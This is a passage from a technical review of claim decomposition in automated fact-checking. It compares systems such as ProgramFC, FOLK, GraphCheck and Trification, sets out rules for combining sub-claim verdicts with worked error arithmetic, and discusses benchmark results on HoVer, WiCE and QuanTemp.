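Jeon and Lee replaced Codex with the newer GPT-4o as the planner, which raised the open-search score on four-hop claims by only 2.5 points and lowered the three-hop score by 1.6. They did not repeat the error analysis, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o wrote better programs that then failed at the search or answering stage.

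Researchers have also begun to automate this kind of diagnosis. *AgentGrad* (2026) uses HoVer to tune a system that writes queries, summarises the evidence and gives a verdict. When the verdict is wrong, the method looks for the component whose correction fixes it and changes only that component's prompt.

### Claims that do not state their steps

ProgramFC works best when the wording of a claim shows how to split it. In the *Interstellar* claim, "both" signals two checks joined by "and", and "the director of" signals a question. Pan and colleagues note that most claims in HoVer and FEVEROUS are worded this way.

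Pan and colleagues' counterexample is "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". A suitable program would look up when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then check that the first date is earlier. The claim mentions no dates, so writing this program requires knowing that people can only use things that exist in their lifetime, and that comparing dates is the easiest way to test the claim. In preliminary experiments, Codex struggled to write correct programs for such claims, though Pan and colleagues give no success rate.

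Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty with implied questions about political claims. The consequence is more serious for a reasoning program, because `Predict` can only combine the results it receives. By contrast, when a question is missing from a list, the verifier may still detect the gap in the evidence.

### Programs written as logic

Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, replaced the program with statements in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. Their system, FOLK, turns a claim into *predicates*, which are relations that can be true or false. One HoVer claim is that Lubabalo Kondlo won a silver medal at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, and that the Games first took place in Beijing in July 2011. FOLK wrote one predicate for the medal,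 `Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal)`, and another for when and where the Games began.

GPT-3.5 writes a question for each predicate, and the system takes the top Google result as the answer. GPT-3.5 then judges each predicate, gives a verdict and writes a short explanation. In this example, Google's result gave December 2011 as the date, so the claim was not supported. ProgramFC uses a fixed logical rule to reach the verdict, whereas FOLK leaves it to GPT-3.5.

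With open search, FOLK scored 66.3 on two-hop HoVer claims, 54.8 on three-hop claims and 60.4 on four-hop claims. ProgramFC with one program scored 71.0, 51.0 and 52.9. Wang and Shu conclude that FOLK works better on more complex claims. But each test had only 100 claims, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, larger than any of these gaps.

In Jeon and Lee's larger test, FOLK scored below ProgramFC for every number of hops with open search (65.1, 59.6 and 56.1 against 70.0, 61.3 and 59.0). Jeon and Lee had replaced Google with BM25 and FLAN-T5, which may have hurt FOLK more than ProgramFC. When they added the gold evidence, FOLK beat ProgramFC by about 1.5 points on three-hop and four-hop claims. FOLK's original advantage may therefore have come partly from Google's better search.

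Another of Wang and Shu's experiments suggests that the predicates help with the verdict as well as the search. When they gave GPT-3.5 the same questions and answers with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, it scored 44.6 on four-hop claims, almost 16 points below FOLK.

### Programs as graphs

Both designs above work through the claim in a single order, which may start with the hardest question, whereas GraphCheck tries several orders. GPT-4o turns the claim into a graph of short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and uses a placeholder for every bridge entity. For example, the graph for the claim that a musician from Tall Birds is a percussionist for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington has two placeholders, one for the musician and one for the band.

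Looking for the musician first is risky because "Tall Birds" could match pages about actual birds. Starting with the band is easier because few bands formed in Issaquah. That search finds Modest Mouse, which helps identify the musician, Davey Brozowski. GraphCheck fills in the placeholders in up to five orders instead of trying to predict the best one. It checks every fact each time and accepts the claim if all the facts hold for at least one order.

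The table gives macro-F1 on HoVer. The combined method first gets a direct verdict from FLAN-T5 and uses GraphCheck only if that verdict is "not supported".

| Method | Evidence | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Open search | 73.24 | 61.29 | 59.74 |
| GraphCheck, one order | Open search | 73.23 | 61.03 | 52.47 |
| GraphCheck, five orders | Open search | 73.44 | 63.46 | 55.84 |
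| Combined | Open search | 73.73 | 64.96 | 63.13 |
| Direct verdict | Gold added | 77.59 | 66.82 | 63.22 |
| GraphCheck, five orders | Gold added | 78.53 | 68.91 | 66.58 |
| Combined | Gold added | 75.30 | 67.23 | 64.46 |

Trying more orders helped most on four-hop claims, which have more bridge entities. But on those claims, GraphCheck alone did worse than a direct verdict unless the gold evidence was available. It rejects a claim if it can't confirm even one of the facts, so a single failed search can make a true claim look unsupported.

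Jeon and Lee think the direct verdict helps with open search because FLAN-T5 can fill gaps in the evidence from memory. Their results only weakly support this, since FLAN-T5 scored between 49 and 52 with no evidence, about the same as guessing. The direct verdict may instead help because it is less strict and accepts true claims that GraphCheck would reject.

GraphCheck also scores higher on complex claims when it is given more passages. Jeon and Lee varied the number of passages from 5 for claims with no bridge entity to 50 for claims with two or more, which raised the four-hop score from 55.84 to 59.84. They chose these passage counts using the claims they tested on, so the gain on new claims would probably be smaller. They also report that GPT-4o often built the graph incorrectly, for example by using a placeholder for something the claim already names.

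### Plans that change while they run

ProgramFC cannot change its program if a search fails, but several later systems can revise their plans. LoCal, by Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), divides the work among several copies of a language model, called *agents*. One splits the claim, others answer questions and check sub-claims, and two evaluate the result. One evaluator checks whether the sub-tasks together mean the same as the claim, which could catch errors like the one about Emery. The other tests whether the reasoning still holds when challenged with the opposite verdict. If either finds a problem, the system corrects its reasoning and tries again.

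Trification, by Barik, Shou and colleagues (2025), writes the plan as a graph in which each step lists the steps it depends on, so that independent steps can run at the same time. It has four kinds of step:

- **Search** looks for evidence.
- **Refine** replaces a vague phrase such as "these actions" with the names that earlier steps found.
- **Think** draws an intermediate conclusion.
- **Judge** gives the verdict.

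If a Think or Judge step lacks evidence, the system can add new steps to the graph. Barik and colleagues compare several systems on open search:

| System | HoVer, two hops | HoVer, three hops | HoVer, four hops | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearChain | 64.46 | 60.30 | 56.54 | 66.69 |
| ProgramFC, five programs | 70.30 | 63.43 | 57.74 | 68.06 |
| LoCal | 72.71 | 64.11 | 61.59 | 68.22 |
| PACAR | 73.13 | 64.07 | 63.82 | 72.61 |
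| Trification, fixed plan | 75.13 | 66.42 | 66.23 | 74.72 |

The ProgramFC scores date from 2023 and were obtained with Codex and FLAN-T5. Trification used a different language model, which Barik and colleagues do not name, so its lead may come from the model rather than the design. The more informative comparison is within Trification, where removing the Refine steps lowered scores by 3.4 to 5.2 points. This suggests that putting names into later steps helps.

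Barik and colleagues conclude from the table that systems that revise their plans do worse than those with a fixed plan, but the evidence is thin. LoCal revises its plan and beats ProgramFC in every column, so the conclusion depends on PACAR, which they count as a fixed planner. The survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) instead describes PACAR as a system that decides while it runs whether to search, reason further or stop. The survey also warns that designs with many agents cost more and are more sensitive to planning errors.

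The test of Trification's own revisions is also hard to interpret. Barik and colleagues took 150 claims from each test set that the fixed plan got wrong and let the system revise its plan up to three times. It scored 28 on two-hop claims, 42 on three-hop claims, 50 on four-hop claims and 60 on FEVEROUS-S. They present this as a large improvement because the fixed plan scores zero on these claims by definition, but there are only two possible verdicts, so flipping a coin would correct about half of them. The test also left out the claims the fixed plan got right, and the revisions might have made some of those wrong. The revising version searched the web, while the fixed version searched only Wikipedia.

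Other researchers routinely let a model rewrite the plan. *D²Plan* (2026), which covers multi-hop questions rather than claims, prompts a model to replace the remaining sub-questions with a new list of one to five after earlier ones have been answered. For the *Interstellar* claim, such a system could drop the question about Cameron once it knew that Nolan was born in London, while ProgramFC would still run it.

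### Does the program explain the verdict?

Pan and colleagues present the program as an explanation that people can read and debug. It shows how the verdict follows from the results of the steps, because `Predict` only applies a logical rule to these results. If `fact_1` is true, changing `fact_2` from false to true changes the verdict.

Reasoning programs meet a fairly strict standard of faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) calls a model's reasoning faithful if it is consistent with the answer and if changing it affects what follows. Ordinary written reasoning can fail this test, because a model can write one argument and reach its answer some other way.

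A faithful program can still contain a false explanation. Suppose step 2 of the *Interstellar* program returned Jonathan Nolan, the film's co-writer, who was also born in London. The verdict would be right, but the program would name the wrong director. With voting, three programs may all return "false", each because of a different step, and then no single program explains the result.

FOLK's explanations are easier to read but less closely linked to the steps. Three annotators ranked 30 of them above explanations from two other prompting methods for coverage, soundness and readability. In the Kondlo example, however, the verdict is correct but the explanation wrongly dates the first Games to December 2012, although the search result gave December 2011.

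#### Answering sub-questions separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question makes a model rely more on its stated reasoning. They used one Anthropic model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA. The model worked in one of three ways:

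- **Chain of thought:** it reasoned step by step in ordinary prose.
- **Sub-questions together:** it wrote and answered sub-questions in a single text.
- **Sub-questions apart:** it answered each sub-question in a fresh prompt without seeing the original question, then combined the answers.

In one test, the researchers had a model insert a mistake into one step and write the rest of the reasoning from there. A model that depends on its reasoning should then often change its answer. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer before the model began.

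| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions together | Sub-questions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions separately made the model depend most on its reasoning and least on the user's suggestion. A prompt containing only "When did Paramore form?" doesn't reveal which final answer the user prefers. However, accuracy fell by about four points because some sub-questions were unclear without the original question.

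The planted-mistake test may exaggerate the difference. With chain of thought, the model still has the full question in its context, so its answer may stay the same because it corrected the mistake.

ProgramFC is closest to the third method because each step runs in its own prompt, but it combines the results with logic instead of a model. A leading phrase in the claim can't influence that last step, although it can still affect how the planner words the other steps.

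#### Answers from memory

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model had no documents, so its sub-answers came from what it had learned in training. In fact-checking, each sub-answer should come from the retrieved passages, but a program's steps do not show whether it did. If `Question("Who directed Interstellar?")` returns "Christopher Nolan", the answer looks the same whether it came from a passage or from FLAN-T5's training.

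Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether verifiers change their verdicts when the evidence is removed. The verifier gave a verdict and cited the sentences it relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for several rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the right answer is "not enough information". Models without special training often kept their original verdict, sometimes citing an irrelevant sentence instead. For example, Llama 3 still supported a claim about the rock band Queen after the sentence confirming it was deleted.

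Not all such cases involve memory. The model may have cited the wrong sentence at first, leaving the real evidence in place, or another sentence may also support the claim. To reduce the problem, Deng and colleagues trained verifiers on each claim both with and without its evidence, teaching them to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. These verifiers depended more on the evidence than those with standard training.

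ProgramFC's `Verify` function returns only true or false, so when a search finds nothing useful, FLAN-T5 must guess or rely on what it learned in training. The program then records the result as though evidence supported it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date or other value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value must be using its memory. Models did this in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the researchers could decide, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. The rate also rose when the false date was further from the real one, so part of the effect may be models rejecting implausible evidence.

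The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers from the text. An automatic check of whether the cited passages supported the answers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

The rates in the two studies measure different things. Abbas and colleagues gave models passages that always contained an answer, and the models mostly used it. In Deng and colleagues' study, the models often answered even though the passages no longer contained an answer. Memory therefore probably influences answers most when a search fails, which happens often on four-hop claims.

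The same substitution could test a reasoning program one step at a time. Replacing "London" with "Toronto" in the passage on Nolan's birth should change `fact_2` from false to true and so change the verdict. If `fact_2` stays false, the step did not use the passage.

Replacing the names in a claim with placeholders is another way to test whether a model is relying on memory, but it needs a control. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on the same claim with and without the names. A large change could mean that the model had recalled facts about those names. The paper also tests GPT-2-XL, which had almost nothing to recall because its training data predates 97.5% of the claims. Its verdicts also shifted towards "true" when the names were replaced, so some of the change comes from the placeholders themselves.

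## Combining sub-claim verdicts into one verdict

A system that checks sub-claims separately has to combine the results into one verdict on the claim. ProgramFC does this with "and", "or" and "not", which its planner chooses for each claim. Most other systems apply the same *aggregation rule* to every claim.

Suppose a verifier scores each sub-claim from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as supported. For the *Interstellar* claim, it might return:

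- James Cameron was born in Canada: 0.9
- Christopher Nolan directed *Interstellar*: 0.9
- Christopher Nolan was born in Canada: 0.4

In the table, $s_i$ is the score of sub-claim *i*, $v_i$ is 1 if that sub-claim is supported and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of sub-claims.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be supported | $v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n$ | 0 | Not supported |
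| Lowest score | $\min(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ | 0.4 | Not supported |
| Harmonic mean | $n / (1/s_1 + \dots + 1/s_n)$ | 0.64 | Supported |
| Ordinary average | $(s_1 + \dots + s_n) / n$ | 0.73 | Supported |
| Majority vote | more than half of the $v_i$ are 1 | 2 of 3 | Supported |
| Share supported | $(v_1 + \dots + v_n) / n$ | 67% | A score, with no verdict |

The claim is false, and only the top two rules reject it. They always agree when they use the same threshold, so both are versions of one strict rule.

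A single low score affects the harmonic mean less than it affects the minimum. Kamoi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for WiCE because taking the lowest score was too sensitive to mistakes by the verifier or the decomposer, and Hu and colleagues adopted it with a threshold of 0.5. If the claim had been true and the 0.4 a mistake, the harmonic mean would have given the right verdict where the lowest score did not.

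A very low score still pulls the harmonic mean down. With two scores of 0.9, the third must fall below about 0.26 to bring the result under 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would stay at 0.6 even if the third score were zero. This effect weakens as the number of sub-claims grows: with nine scores of 0.9, the tenth must fall below 0.1. If the verifier returns only 1 or 0, a single 0 makes the harmonic mean zero, which is equivalent to the strict rule that every sub-claim must be supported.

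When a system combines several passages for one sub-claim, it needs the opposite approach. One good passage is enough, so Kamoi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues take the highest passage score. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a system that ignores neutral sentences when it combines evidence, because four unrelated sentences could otherwise outweigh one that settles the claim. A system cannot ignore a neutral result for a sub-claim, because that result leaves part of the claim unconfirmed.

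### How errors add up

Suppose the verifier judges each sub-claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Under the strict rule, a true claim with five sub-claims passes only if the verifier gets all five right, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

If one of the five is false, the claim passes only if the verifier accepts the four true sub-claims and also wrongly accepts the false one. The chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 6.6%, so the rule rejects the claim about 93% of the time. Looser rules reverse the problem:

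| Rule, with five sub-claims | True claim accepted | Claim with one false part rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All must be supported | 59% | 93% |
| One unsupported part allowed | 92% | 31% |
| Majority vote | 99% | 5% |

A majority vote is therefore almost useless for finding a single false detail in a long claim. The strict rule finds it but rejects two in five true claims. With ten sub-claims, it would accept only 35% of true claims. To accept 90% of true claims with five sub-claims, the verifier would have to judge each one correctly 98% of the time.

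The strict rule's verdict is also more reliable than its explanation. When one of the five parts is false, the verifier rejects only that part 59% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the claim still fails, but the verifier wrongly marks at least one true part as unsupported.

#### When errors are shared

Errors on sub-claims are often not independent. If a search returns pages about someone else with the same name, every sub-claim about that person may fail together. Suppose this happens for 5% of claims, the verifier's errors on the rest are independent, and its overall accuracy on true sub-claims is still 90%. The verifier is then right about 94.7% of the time when the search succeeds, so a true claim with five parts passes 0.95 × 0.947⁵, or about 72% of the time. The strict rule therefore accepts 13 points more of the true claims than it would if all the errors were independent.

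Shared errors can also make a false claim pass. If the decomposer's wording or the verifier's memory leads the verifier to accept everything about a subject, neither the four true sub-claims nor a stricter rule will prevent this. Akhter and colleagues name the pattern of sub-claim errors as one reason results with decomposition have been inconsistent.

The true labels of sub-claims from the same claim also match somewhat more often than they would by chance. In WiCE's development set, the cited articles support 55.8% of sub-claims and 33.0% of whole claims. Every claim has at least two sub-claims, so if support were independent, at most 0.558², or 31%, of claims would be fully supported. The articles support no part of 12.3% of claims, compared with at most 7% under independence. The remaining 54.7% of claims are partially supported.

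#### Noise from the other steps

Hu and colleagues extend the arithmetic to searching and splitting. They estimate accuracy without splitting as $A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$, where $A(k_o)$ is the verifier's accuracy on a claim as complex as the original and $e_r$ is the chance that one search misleads it. With splitting, the estimate is

$$A(k_d) \times (1 - E_d) \times (1 - E_r)$$

Here $A(k_d)$ is the accuracy on the simpler sub-claims, $E_d$ is the error the decomposer adds, and $E_r$ is the search error accumulated over all sub-claims.

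Suppose splitting raises the verifier's accuracy from 75% to 95%, the decomposer spoils 5% of claims, and each search independently fails 5% of the time. Checking the claim whole gives an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.95, or 71%. Splitting it into three sub-claims gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95³, or 77%, but splitting it into ten gives only 54%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of noise separately, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Their formula also counts the verifier's accuracy once, however many sub-claims there are, so it understates the losses under a strict rule.

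#### A test of the strict rule

*DecMetrics* applies the strict rule to LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with source documents. Its own small decomposer split the claims, and seven verifiers checked the parts. Balanced accuracy fell for all seven, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. The best verifier, MiniCheck-FT5, dropped from 74.7% on whole claims to 72.4% on the split ones.

The paper attributes the extra errors to the rule, since a claim can fail because of a minor detail that is hard to verify. The arithmetic above makes that plausible, but the paper tests no other rule and doesn't report whether those errors were true claims that failed. Accuracy also depends on the decomposer. When GPT-4 split the claims, accuracy rose for three verifiers, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

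### Three labels and "half true"

With three labels, a rule has to decide which label wins when the sub-claims disagree. Suppose the evidence supports two sub-claims and refutes a third:

- **Refuted wins.** The claim is refuted if any part is. Otherwise it is "not enough information" if any part is, and supported only if every part is.
- **Mixed means partial.** In WiCE, a claim is supported or not supported only if all its sub-claims share that label. Any other mixture makes it "partially supported".
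- **Majority vote.** The claim is supported, by two to one.

*CREDENCE* gives two of these rules for the same experiment. It first describes the verdict as the majority label of the sub-claims, but when discussing the results it says that the rule is not a majority vote and that any refuted part refutes the claim.

The paper never states which rule produced its accuracy figures, but its worked example fits only the second rule. The example uses two scientific claims, one true and one false, that differ only in whether a gene variant is "delaying" or "causing" the degeneration of certain neurons. Without splitting, the verifier labeled both "supported". After splitting, it labeled two parts of the false claim "supported" and the third "refuted", and the final verdict was "refuted", whereas a majority vote would have returned "supported".

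The figures below are accuracies with the same verifier, a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3.

| Dataset | Whole claim | Split by CREDENCE | Split with FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (political claims) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

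The gain on SciFact is the largest, but some of it may come from the rule that any refuted part makes the whole claim refuted. The paper's SciFact set has 124 refuted claims and 64 supported ones, so answering "refuted" every time would score 66%, well above the 54.1% from checking whole claims. The rule returns "refuted" more often, which helps on such a dataset whether or not the verifier has found the real error.

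The test also leaves out many of the claims for which the choice of rule matters most. *CREDENCE* drops FEVER's "not enough information" claims, about a third of that test set, and PubHealth's "unproven" and "mixture" claims, about 44% of that test set. On LIAR-PLUS it keeps the "half true" claims and counts them as supported, whereas Hu and colleagues count the same PolitiFact rating as unsupported. If a half-true claim has one false part and the verifier finds it, the strict rule's answer counts as wrong in the *CREDENCE* test and right in Hu and colleagues' test.

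A separate label for mixed claims avoids that choice, but a majority vote will rarely select it. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that labels numerical claims as true, false or conflicting. It combines several lines of reasoning about one claim instead of several sub-claims. For each label, the system combines the scores of the best lines, up to five, with a small bonus based on their number, so scattered support for "conflicting" can add up. According to the paper, this may explain the system's better score on conflicting claims.

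### Share supported, and how to inflate it

A share avoids a single verdict altogether. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used one because generated text usually mixes true and false statements. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. They considered labels such as "partially supported" too subjective, and a strict rule would give zero both to a text with two-thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. The score of a text *y* is

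$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average score of the texts it writes, excluding prompts it declines to answer. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58.3% but declined 14.2% of the prompts. Counting those as zero would lower its score to 50.0%. The score also doesn't fall when a text leaves out important facts, because it measures precision, not completeness.

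The formula also gives every fact equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), so getting someone's profession wrong lowers the score as much as getting a minor award wrong. A model can therefore raise its score by adding trivial facts. If a biography has ten facts and five are right, it scores 50%. Adding ten sentences that say the subject is a person, each worded differently, raises the score to 15 out of 20, or 75%.

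Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, remove such padding between splitting and checking:

1. A model estimates how probable each sub-claim is, given only generic facts such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". The sub-claim's weight is minus the logarithm of that probability. A sub-claim with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6.
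2. An optimiser chooses the set of sub-claims with the highest total weight, on condition that no chosen sub-claim implies another. At least a set share of them must also follow from the original text.
3. The score is the share of the chosen sub-claims that the source supports.

"Nolan directed a film" and "Nolan directed *Interstellar*" cannot both stay, because the second implies the first. The second stays because it has the higher weight. In the experiments, the researchers also excluded any sub-claim that the generic facts already imply, such as "Nolan is a person".

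To test the method, they trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

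Without Core, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than the ordinary Mistral, even though its output contained almost no information. Core removes that advantage, but it also changes the scores of ordinary text. The score for Mistral's ordinary medical answers, measured with SAFE, fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. The researchers did not compare the scores with human judgements, so the test shows that Core resists padding but not whether its scores for ordinary text are more accurate.

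Repeated sub-claims also distort verdicts on single claims. Each duplicate gives the verifier another chance to reject a true claim under the strict rule, and gives one fact an extra vote under a majority vote. The earlier example sentence gets the subject of John Nash's degrees wrong. A majority vote would reject it with the split from FActScore's prompt, because most of those sub-claims repeat the error, but accept it with the researchers' manual split.

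### What separate verdicts cannot recover

Every part of a claim can be true while the whole is false:

| Link between the parts | Claim | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Order | James Cameron directed *Avatar* before he directed *Titanic* | *Titanic* came out 12 years earlier |
| Comparison | Christopher Nolan, born in 1970, is older than James Cameron, born in 1954 | Cameron is 16 years older |
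| Cause | Cameron moved to California because *Titanic* won the Oscar for best picture | He moved there decades before he made the film |

If a decomposer splits the claim about order into "Cameron directed *Avatar*" and "Cameron directed *Titanic*", a good verifier gives both a score of 1, and every formula in this section returns its highest value. Changing the thresholds or weights will not help, because the verifier never received the false part of the claim.

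Hu and colleagues found this error in real splits. One claim was that French authorities had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised Emmanuel Macron's comments on Islam. The decomposer kept the cancellations and the deportations but dropped the reason. The prompt in *CREDENCE* causes the same loss by instructing the model to split "A because B" into A and B.

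Decomposition can also lose a claim's emphasis. Another of Hu and colleagues' examples claimed that other countries had proved the US Food and Drug Administration wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The decomposer split it into three sub-claims: other countries have proved something, the agency withdrew its approval, and hydroxychloroquine was considered a COVID drug. All three could be judged true while the accusation goes unchecked. Even if the decomposer had kept the accusation, equal weights would be a poor fit because the accusation matters more than the background facts.

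Splitting can also make a true claim fail. For example, the Arctic Ocean is surrounded by North America, Europe and Asia together, but one split turned this into three statements, each naming a single continent. A strict reader would reject all three.

The simplest repair is to keep the link in the sub-claims. Hu and colleagues' corrected version of the visa claim repeats "due to Imran Khan's criticism" in both parts. This lets a verifier reject a false cause, but an error about the cause makes both sub-claims fail, so the share of supported sub-claims drops to zero even if both numbers are right. Putting the cause in its own sub-claim would avoid this.

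A system can also give a language model the original claim and the sub-verdicts, as FOLK does, and let it choose the final verdict. The model can then detect an unchecked link, which a formula cannot do. It still needs evidence about the link, and searches for the separate parts may not have found any. Pages that confirm the number of cancelled visas might not mention why France cancelled them, so the model would have to guess or search again.

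## Whether decomposition makes the final verdict more accurate

Studies disagree on whether splitting a claim makes the final verdict more accurate. Kamoi and colleagues, who introduced the WiCE dataset, found that splitting its claims made their verifier more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024), by another team, applied the same splitting prompt to nine datasets, including WiCE, and found no consistent benefit. Splitting has since improved verdicts on numerical claims in one test and slightly worsened them in another.

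### Where the results conflict

*MiniCheck* tested eight verifiers on claims already paired with documents, so no search was needed. The verifier judged each sub-claim separately, and a claim passed only if all its sub-claims did. Splitting claims raised GPT-4's average balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%. For the seven smaller verifiers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Claims typically had two to four sub-claims, and costs rose by about the same factor. The cost of checking 13,000 test claims with GPT-4 rose from $107 to $212.

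The MiniCheck paper trains a verifier of the same name to check several facts at once. GPT-4 wrote training documents in which each part of a claim could be supported only by combining two separate sentences, then wrote versions that omitted one of those sentences and so no longer supported the claim. A verifier trained this way has less need for a separate splitting step, and the best version lost 1.4 points when one was added. The paper notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding the evidence, even if not for judging it.

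The results on numerical claims seem to support that distinction. *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) collects 15,514 fact-checked claims containing numbers or dates. It compares searching a collection of web snippets with the claim itself, with the steps of a ProgramFC program, and with yes-or-no questions in the style of ClaimDecomp. Each method supplied three snippets per claim to a classifier, which labeled the claim true, false or conflicting. Macro-F1 was 52.5 with the claim, 53.4 with the programs and 57.1 with the questions. On claims that compare quantities, the questions raised it from 40.7 to 53.6.

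V and colleagues credit the gain to better evidence for partly correct claims. The scores for each class only partly fit that explanation, because F1 rose by 9.2 points for false claims, 4.5 for conflicting ones and 0.2 for true ones. The test also favoured the questions, since the researchers had used them to collect some of the snippets. The classifier also read the questions with the snippets, so the questions may have helped it directly. In the later QuanTemp++ experiments, the methods that saw only the claim beat a search with the claim itself by just one to two points.

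The gain from decomposition disappeared when a model could make several attempts at each claim. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each QuanTemp claim ten times. They took either the majority verdict or the verdict from the attempt ranked highest by a second model, which was trained to recognise successful reasoning.

| How the system chose the verdict | Macro-F1 without sub-questions | Macro-F1 with sub-questions |
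|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten attempts | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Best of ten, chosen by a trained model | 53.2 | 51.8 |

They suggest that ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim, so the sub-questions add little. Some sub-questions also concern side issues and mislead the reasoning.

A master's thesis from the same project, *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims* (Chungkham, 2025), gives an example of decomposition leading to a wrong verdict. The claim is that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget included a big cut to the CDC, the US public health agency. The evidence shows that Paul proposed a 20% cut, so the claim is true. Llama judged it correctly without sub-questions, but with them it also checked whether the cut had taken effect, found no answer, and labeled the claim conflicting. Of 40 true claims that the model misjudged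 after decomposition, Chungkham attributed 24 to this kind of overthinking and 12 to irrelevant evidence.

The thesis also compares four models on QuanTemp, with one attempt per claim. The last column gives results when the system split only the claims that a classifier predicted would need splitting.

| Model | Whole claim | Always split | Sometimes split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.1 | 46.4 | 44.2 |
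| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 42.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on QuanTemp | 51.3 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

GPT-3.5 had the lowest score on whole claims and gained the most from splitting them into sub-questions. Without sub-questions, it almost never used the "conflicting" label, and nearly all of its gain came from that class.

Even for a single model, the effect of splitting on each class varied with the number of attempts. With one attempt, splitting raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on conflicting claims from 30.6 to 38.8 and lowered it on true claims from 41.2 to 31.7. With the best of ten attempts, splitting lowered F1 on conflicting claims from 40.3 to 35.2 and barely changed it on true claims.

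### Weak and strong verifiers

Hu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, varying the text, the decomposer and the verifier. They used the claims in WiCE and ClaimDecomp, which average about 35 tokens, and two sets of chatbot answers. FELM has 184 answers from ChatGPT, averaging 67 tokens, and BingChat has 396 from Microsoft's Bing, averaging 352 tokens.

GPT-4o-mini split each text into sub-claims with the prompts from VeriScore, Claim-Split or FActScore. The system then searched for each sub-claim on Wikipedia for WiCE and on Google for the other datasets. One of three verifiers scored the sub-claims, and the harmonic mean of the scores decided the verdict. The weakest was AlignScore, a 355-million-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another. The others were a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives balanced accuracy.

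| Dataset | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore | Claim-Split | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
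| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
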